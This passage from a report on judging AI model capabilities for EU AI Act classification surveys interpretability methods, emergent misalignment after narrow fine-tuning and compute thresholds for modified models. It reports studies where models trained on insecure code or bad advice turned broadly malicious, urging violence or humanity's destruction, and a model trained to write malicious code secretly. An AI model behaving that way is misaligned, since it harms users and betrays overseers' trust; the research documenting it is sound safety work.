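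They also came closer than anyone else discussed here to predicting results on a task without testing it. They recorded the pattern of activity inside a model as it did each task, and used the similarity between patterns to predict how accuracy on a composite task had developed during training. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. However, they left out tasks on which accuracy barely changed during training. In practice, these were composites that involve reversing a word, and the models usually never learned them. The method also extracts a task's pattern only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so nobody can apply it to a task until the model has succeeded at it.

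## What has been found inside models that perform many tasks

A test of how well a model translates contracts is weak evidence of how well it plans laboratory procedures, unless the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both. Interpretability researchers look for these mechanisms directly, which anyone who has the model's weights can do. They have found that models reuse many of their parts across tasks, but that a part can do different things in different tasks, and a single task can use several mechanisms at once.

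Nearly all of these models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token's updated hidden state. Researchers can record any of these numbers, or change them while the model runs to see whether the output changes. These interventions matter because an internal pattern can appear during a task without helping to perform it.

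### Switching off neurons

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, looked for the neurons on which particular tasks depend. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b on a mixture of tasks. Six of the datasets they tested call for a label, such as whether a review is positive, and six call for written text, such as a summary. They scored every neuron's relevance to each task as

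$$R = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega}\,\omega\right|$$

where $\omega$ is the neuron's output and $L$ is the loss on the task. This approximates how much the loss would change if the neuron's output were zero, and it saves switching off the neurons one by one.

The researchers then actually switched off the top 10% of neurons. The average score on the labelling tasks fell from 87.7 to 76.0, compared with 84.8 when they switched off the same number of neurons at random. On the writing tasks it fell from 45.6 to 32.0, compared with 42.3 for random neurons.

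Leng and Xiong call these neurons "task-specific", which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. Every task has a top 10% of neurons, however the network is organised. The random control shows that the neurons matter to their task, but other tasks might need them just as much. The tasks' sets of neurons do overlap. The study's most useful result for an assessor is that, as Leng and Xiong fine-tuned a larger share of the neurons relevant to three labelling tasks, the overlap with other labelling tasks grew, and so did the model's scores on them. Its scores on writing tasks stayed about where they had been without any training. Leng and Xiong conclude that overlap is associated with generalisation but does not guarantee it.

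They also compared the weights of the neurons relevant to different tasks, and found that similarity correlated with generalisation at between 0.79 and 0.97. Each correlation comes from only six models, three trained on labelling and three on writing, so a simple divide between the two kinds of task could produce most of the correlation.

### The same parts in different roles

Whether two tasks share a mechanism depends on the level of detail at which the model is examined. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for some behaviour of a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits for six tasks in the small model Llama-3.2-3B and finds 17 components common to all six. Fourteen of these are whole blocks of neurons, so two tasks could use the same block but different neurons within it. Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific to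 a task, but even two examples of the same task share only a small fraction of these neurons.

A model can also use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) splits four simple tasks, including arithmetic and continuing a sequence, into 32 variants. Circuits found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another, and the overlap between circuits was a poor guide to when this would happen. Overlap was measured on the most important connections, as the number in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs of variants whose circuits worked for each other and not much lower, at 0.45, for pairs whose circuits failed in both directions.

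*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that an attention head used in two tasks may respond to different facts in each and affect later components differently. So an assessor can't conclude, just because two tasks share components, that a model good at one will be good at the other.

### A vector that selects the task

A model can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", it continues with "dry". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines where the model stores the information that the task is to give opposites.

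They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of many such prompts, and averaged it to get $\bar a^t$, the head's typical output for task $t$. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model could no longer work out the task, and restored one head at a time to its typical output. If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt and $y$ the right answer, the effect of head $a$ is the resulting rise in the probability of $y$:

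$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

They averaged this effect over all tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of the 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' typical outputs for that task.

Adding the vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network makes the model do the task without any examples. On six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it. Todd and colleagues could also, to some extent, add two vectors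 to get a combined task.

In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reported a similar result by a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" followed by an irrelevant word, and copied the hidden state at the final arrow. They then pasted it into a run that contained only "Corn →". Across 18 tasks, models with the pasted state kept 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in view, while without it they reached only 10–20%. In another test, the prompt's examples changed verbs from present to past tense, but the pasted state came from a task about "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

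These results suggest that different tasks share components, since the same few attention heads carry the vectors for many tasks. They also help explain why a model can still do a task when the prompt is reworded. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that, on average, 73% of the heads it identifies with a task are the same whether the prompt gives examples or instructions. It also finds that unrelated tasks often have distinct heads, which limits how much is shared.

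A function vector only selects a task. The later layers still have to perform it, and finding the vector does not explain how they do so. Hendel and colleagues leave open how the model forms and uses the vector, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood. Almost all the tasks studied have answers of about one word. Todd and colleagues built their vectors from prompts that the model had answered correctly, and tested them mainly on words it could already handle when given ten examples. An assessor therefore cannot use the method to discover an ability that no test has yet shown.

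### Tracing how one answer comes about

Anthropic has developed a way to trace the steps between a prompt and a model's answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the method uses a "replacement model", described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement model imitates the original but uses 30 million "features" in place of the blocks of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the last digit of a sum.

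For one prompt and one output token, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. They delete the weak links and group similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph. The graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce, and it takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers check it by suppressing or swapping the features inside Claude.

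Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time. They found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they investigated.

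The experiment on languages is encouraging for an assessor who has to cover all the EU's official languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active in all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, though they had to set the new features to six times their normal strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. These results give some reason to expect a test in English to be informative about the model's behaviour in French or Chinese, but the experiment did not include a language with little training text, such as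 Maltese.

Addition gives a clearer case of reuse. To work out 36 + 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately looks up that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together these yield 95. The feature for "6 plus 9" also turned up in text that contains no sums. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Swapping in the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. This is better evidence of reuse than overlapping circuits, because changing the shared part changed the output in the new setting as expected.

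Two details limit what an assessor could conclude from finding this mechanism. The model has to recognise that a citation calls for addition before it can use the mechanism, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does that. A model might therefore have a mechanism and fail to apply it to a new task. An assessor also can't rely on the model's own account of how it works. Claude said that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is not how the mechanism works.

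These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what was happening in the model.

### Concepts that many tasks can use

If many tasks draw on the same internal representation of a concept, changing it once should change all of them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on newer Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds out which words a hidden state would tend to make the model say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

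$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which measures how a small change in the hidden state at token $t$ affects the final layer at that token or any later one, $t'$, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, across 50 two-step questions like this one.

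The more direct test of whether tasks share concepts used one swap for several questions. When "France" was changed to "China" inside the model, prompts about France's capital, language and continent all produced answers for China. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of them, and in 101 of them at double strength. It worked most often for countries and least often for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently. So different tasks can use a common store of concepts, but by this measure it accounts for only about half of the cases.

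Gurnee and colleagues then blocked the ten strongest of these word directions at every token, across a range of layers, and ran the model on 14 tasks. Scores hardly changed for judging sentiment, finding an answer in a passage, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores dropped to near zero on two-step questions, and on translation, summarising and writing sonnets they fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

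This result makes it harder to meet the need in premise (3) for a reliable account of how abilities go together. The altered model gets nearly the same examination score as the original but is far less able to reason internally. The experiment shows that a model's internal workings do not require these two abilities to go together, although nobody would release a model damaged in this way, and the two may well rise together in ordinary models. Gurnee and colleagues also say they cannot predict whether any given task will depend on this store of concepts.

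### Predicting behaviour from the inside

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues used a model's internal activity to predict whether its answers would be correct on inputs unlike those used to build the predictor. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model has computed the intermediate values that a right answer requires. On the unfamiliar inputs, predictors based on internal features known to affect the model's answers did better than predictors based on internal patterns with no known causal role.

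This is close to what premise (3) requires, but the predictions are about new inputs to a task whose mechanism researchers have already worked out. Predicting success on a new kind of task is harder. Liu, Sun and colleagues' forecasts for composite tasks come somewhat closer to this, but only for tasks at which the model has already succeeded.

Researchers can also read too much into a model's internal signals. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which benchmark a question came from. The probe succeeds, but a similar classifier given only the prompt does nearly as well, so most of the signal could reflect how the questions look. For now, predicting scores from other scores takes fewer resources. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng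 and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict a model's scores on other public benchmarks from its scores on five, with a median error of about 4 points.

### What an assessor would need

An assessor classifying a model from its internals would need either a list of its abilities or proof that it lacks a particular dangerous one. A provider contesting the presumption of systemic risk based on training compute would need the latter.

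Attribution graphs cannot supply the list, because each one explains only one token of one answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained person can usually understand a graph's overall structure within one or two hours. At one hour per graph, a full-time analyst would need more than 130 years to study just one prompt for each of the 240,000 combinations of language, subject and request counted earlier.

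Showing that a model lacks an ability is even harder, because an assessor would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and models commonly run several in parallel. The ability might also depend on steps that the model writes down. When Gurnee and colleagues blocked the store of concepts, Claude did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. An assessor who looked only for a mechanism that solves the problem without written steps could miss an ability that the model has when it can write them.

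Lindsey and colleagues accept that failing to find a problem with their present methods should lower one's suspicion only slightly. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and that the search would find it a quarter of the time if it were there. (The quarter is only for illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate.) After an unsuccessful search the chance is

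$$\frac{0.1\times 0.75}{0.1\times 0.75+0.9}\approx 7.7\%$$

If the search worked 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%, which could reasonably affect a decision. It is unclear whether interpretability can become that reliable, or whether anyone could verify that it had.

### Whether the gap will close

Lindsey and colleagues regard their tools as a stepping stone. They know where the tools fail and expect that work on those failures can bring the understanding that safety requires. Progress since then gives this view some support. Once researchers have computed the Jacobian lens, it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so they can apply it to whole conversations. It also works on much more capable models than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it has revealed things that the output did not show, such as the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained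 to write malicious code.

The main reason for doubt is that the difficulty may lie more in the models than in the tools. Lindsey and colleagues describe "massive complexity" as their most consistent finding, even for simple prompts. If variants of basic arithmetic can use different circuits, there may be no short description of how a model does chemistry, and better tools would only reveal more detail. The Jacobian lens is also limited, because it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers who use it.

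The doubters have the stronger case for any classification regulators must make now, because no method described here has shown that a model lacks an ability. The longer-term question is open. Researchers could help settle it by examining a model's internals, publishing a forecast of which unfamiliar tasks it will fail, and only then running the tests.

Internal evidence is more useful when it suggests that a model has an ability. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens could reveal a protein's biological function when Claude had read only the raw sequence. An assessor who saw that in a new model would have good reason to test its biological abilities more thoroughly, whatever its benchmark scores.

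## How training on one task changes behaviour on others

Researchers can test directly how tasks are connected by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on one task and measuring how its behaviour on others changes. They can compare the fine-tuned model with the original, and they can fine-tune a second copy on similar but harmless data to check that the content of the training made the difference. The reliable account of abilities that premise (3) calls for should predict the results of such experiments.

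Transfer means that training on one task affects performance on another, usually improving it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after training on insecure code. After they trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, only 0.5% of its answers were malicious.

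Interference happens when two tasks require different changes to the same weights, so that training on one disrupts the other. Forgetting is the loss of an ability. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, mostly of bad answers, and measured the side effects. On average, Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, while its scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following rose by one point. The model apparently kept its abilities, but the new training interfered with its use of them. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points on the same tests, which looks more like forgetting. Domingues and colleagues did not trace either drop to particular weights, so interference and forgetting are only the most likely explanations for the scores.

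### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known side effect of fine-tuning in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. (The word "emergent" has nothing to do with the size of the model here, unlike in "emergent ability".)

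In the most informative control, recounted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course and trained a model on it. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the flawed code alone could not explain the effect, and the intent implied by the examples seemed to matter.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and used GPT-4o to write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned models on each set of answers, gave them 44 general prompts, and counted responses that showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of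 wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting first. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. This caused significant misalignment in many of the subjects they tried. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, with no text to imitate, which suggests that wrong answers can cause misalignment without passing on hidden traces of malice from another model that wrote them.

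Much smaller models show the effect too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters: one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. On 168 prompts outside the training subject, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were coherent and misaligned.

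The original result came as a surprise because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the natural description of the training task, "producing insecure code", has little in common with the natural description of its effect, "being generally evil". The evaluation included questions chosen in advance, and *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) lists 48 pre-registered ones, on subjects such as creative writing and medical advice. But researchers could choose these questions without predicting the answers. Although they could look for the effect with other data and models once it was known, they still could not calculate how strong it would be in a given model before training it.

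### An explanation by personas

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, including malicious ones. If fine-tuning rewards bad advice, strengthening a character who would give it is an easy way to make that advice more probable. That character also has other habits, so the model's behaviour changes even on questions that the training did not cover.

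To test this, they compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning, using a method similar to the one behind the attribution graphs described earlier. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it became misaligned. The feature most effective at making it misaligned was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Suppressing this feature made the fine-tuned models behave better, and its activity distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

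*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds evidence that the characters exist before fine-tuning. In its experiments, removing a small set of internal directions, already present in the original model, throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

Haseeb and Tahir ranked the attention heads that contributed most to misalignment in each of their three models, and the same three heads were in the top five each time. When they restored the top five to their original behaviour, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. The fall was smaller in the medical model, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and restoring random heads produced a third of that fall. This experiment used only nine prompts.

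Assessors might also get an early warning from the persona explanation. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. Their tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic-persona feature was already more active when 5% was bad. This is the closest that research on emergent misalignment has come to a forecast. However, the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and they say it is unclear how well the approach would work for a problem nobody has identified yet.

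The explanation is also incomplete. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the texts most closely related to these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers derived from them did. If more exposure to villains were enough to cause misalignment, the stories should have reliably caused it too. Other researchers put more emphasis on the intent implied by the data, or on the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that these accounts make competing predictions, but nobody can yet test them against one another because each is based on different models, data and methods.

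### How much the results depend on the questions and the model

Most of these studies use another language model as a judge to score each answer for alignment and coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The share of answers judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticise many studies for asking only around 50 questions, and some for asking fewer than ten.

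Their other objection is that any unusual training may make a model behave worse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. The model gave misaligned answers in 5.88% of its coherent responses after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and in 4.52% after training on scatological themes. This weakens the claim that bad examples teach a model to be bad, at least where the measured rates are low. It should not reassure a regulator, though, because even an innocent modification can have such side effects.

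Domingues and colleagues built a larger test to deal with some of these problems. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before the training and $r'$ after it, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

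which is the increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. A rise in deception from 50% to 65% of answers, for instance, gives a shift of 0.3. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for six of the eight models.

| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
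| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The same procedure changed one model greatly and another very little, and size does not explain the difference. Loss of ability may explain part of Ministral's result but hardly explains Llama's. The method may explain why Qwen3.8 seemed almost unaffected. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and in Qwen3.8 it reached the attention parts of only 16 of the 64 layers. They also trained each model only once per dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

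The choice of questions can hide the effect altogether. On the eight questions that most studies use, the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment score of 0.00, but on the larger test their discrimination shifted by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues found that 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming.

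The controls provide strong evidence that narrow training can change behaviour widely. So far, researchers have learned how much a particular model will change, and in which ways, only by training it and testing it. This supports premise (4) and means that an assessor can't assume an original model's test results apply to a modified version.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Under the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new one, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the company as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original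 model.

For a model trained with $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP if it is not.

A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document the modification and the data used for it, but not the whole model. If the original was classed as a systemic-risk model, the new model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the obligations for systemic-risk models.

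The rule does not apply to the original provider. Anything a provider does to its own model after the main pre-training run starts counts as a further stage of the same model, however much compute it takes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, notes that this is explicit in the final text. The provider must still keep adding up the compute and notify the Commission if the total passes $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider must also keep assessing the risks. If the Commission has accepted a provider's case for taking a model out of the class, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

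The same change to a model can therefore have different legal consequences depending on who makes it. This can be unclear, for example when a customer supplies the data but the fine-tuning runs on the developer's servers. The guidelines leave such cases to be assessed individually and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor.

The Commission prefers a fraction to a fixed amount because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would apply to modifiers of large models sooner than to modifiers of small ones. The rule is also easy to check, and small companies can apply it without testing a model's behaviour. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking".

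### Comparing behaviour before and after

Another of the external studies published by the Joint Research Centre would look at what the modification did to the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest testing both versions and comparing their levels of ability in the four domains mentioned earlier, such as quantitative and logical reasoning. With $C_{o,i}$ for the original model's level in domain $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ for the altered model's, the distance between them is

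$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Suppose the original model has levels 3, 3, 2 and 4. If distance is the sum of the differences, an altered model with levels 3, 3, 2 and 2 is at distance 2, and so is one that is half a level lower in every domain. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered using only the largest single difference, which would be 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. They prefer the sum because it counts every change and adds up over successive modifications, as long as these do not undo one another. If it did not add up, a modifier could stay below the threshold by making many small changes.

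They also describe a more sensitive measure, CAPA, which compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. If both versions get 80% of four-option questions right and choose the same option 90% of the time, chance agreement is about 65% and $\kappa$ is about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical answers. Their ability levels could be the same even though they disagree on one question in ten. CAPA is better at detecting narrow changes, but its result depends heavily on which questions the assessor uses. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability levels because the law defines these models by the breadth of what they can do.

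Testing every modified model would be a burden, so they also propose a way to find cheaper indicators:

1. Choose one method of modification and list what one can measure about it, such as compute, amount of data or number of weights changed.
2. Design experiments that vary these quantities systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each model's ability levels move.
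5. If the quantities predict the movement well enough, turn the threshold for behaviour into a threshold for those quantities.

One example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. A regulator could reduce the weights of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and check whether the number of bits predicts the loss of ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this experiment but report no results. The example shows why compute can't be the only indicator, since they don't consider compute a relevant measure for quantisation.

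They regard thresholds as a matter of policy and set none. They also know of no technique that would let a provider predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

### Where compute and behaviour part ways

A modification that uses a lot of compute can change a model very little. If another company took a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens of the same kind of text, it would use 40% of the original compute and so become a provider. According to the Chinchilla formula given earlier, the model's loss would fall by only about 0.008, or 0.4%. Most users would probably not notice the difference, but this figure is calculated, not measured, and a small fall in average loss could hide a new and rare skill.

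Haseeb and Tahir's medical model is a real example of the opposite. Its fine-tuning took 397 steps of 16 examples, each no longer than 2,048 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is at most $2.3\times10^{17}$ FLOP, about 140,000 times less than the lower of the two substitute thresholds. Yet more than a quarter of the model's answers to questions outside medicine were misaligned. A copy trained on harmless medical advice gave no such answers in a small trial, though that trial used different prompts.

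A 3-billion-parameter model that recommends crime is unlikely to pose a systemic risk, but the same gap could matter more for a model in the systemic-risk class. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a modification using little compute had significantly changed the systemic risk. But a modifier who relies on the figure would have no reason to test for such a change.

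The method that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer might also miss emergent misalignment, because their profiles measure a model's abilities and emergent misalignment mainly affects its tendencies. Llama-3.3-70B moved almost a third of the way towards the worst possible behaviour in Domingues and colleagues' tests but lost less than two points of ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave this to future work.

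The Commission's guidelines make those who carry out large modifications responsible for systemic risk, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" what such modifications will do. Emergent misalignment also weakens this reason for the rule, because it shows that small modifications can have unforeseen effects too. Nobody foresaw how fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code would change its behaviour.

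## Whether training compute predicts what a model can do

EU rules use training compute as a stand-in for capability in both the one-third criterion for modified models and the presumption that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Unlike most other indicators, compute can be estimated by a developer before the model exists. It also predicts quite accurately how well a model will predict text on average. But it is much less reliable for predicting whether the model will succeed at a particular task, which is what an assessor wants to know.

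### Counting the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first needs only the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter. For models that use only part of their network for each token, $N$ counts only the parameters in use.

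Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 3.8\times10^{9} \times 3.3\times10^{12} \approx 7.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP. This is a little below the Commission's rule of thumb for generality, and training on a third more text would put the model above it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. A more detailed count, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives $4.06\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low.

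The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reach, usually 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips that can each do about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about 67 days to reach $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations. Across 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size rarely matters when thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart. Deciding which operations should count is harder, especially when one model helps to train another.

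### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, data or compute. Developers fit it to small, cheap models and use it to forecast the loss of an expensive one. These forecasts work well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that loss has followed such curves over more than a ten-million-fold range.

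The Chinchilla formula given earlier predicts a loss about 0.22 lower for Llama 3.1 405B than for the 3.8-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own models and text. A difference of 0.22 means that 500 times as much compute would multiply the typical probability the model gives the right next token by only about 1.25. This improvement could come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from a few abilities that the smaller model lacks entirely. In the quantization model, for example, learning a new skill barely changes the average loss.

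Erben and colleagues conclude that training compute correlates weakly with a model's average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict its performance on any individual task.

Loss might predict a model's capabilities better than training compute does. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities beforehand. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently on tasks. Even if loss matched capability perfectly, an assessor could only infer a model's capabilities from those of another model with the same loss. This would not help with a model whose loss is lower than that of any earlier model, and the AI Act's test of high-impact capabilities matters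 most for such models.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

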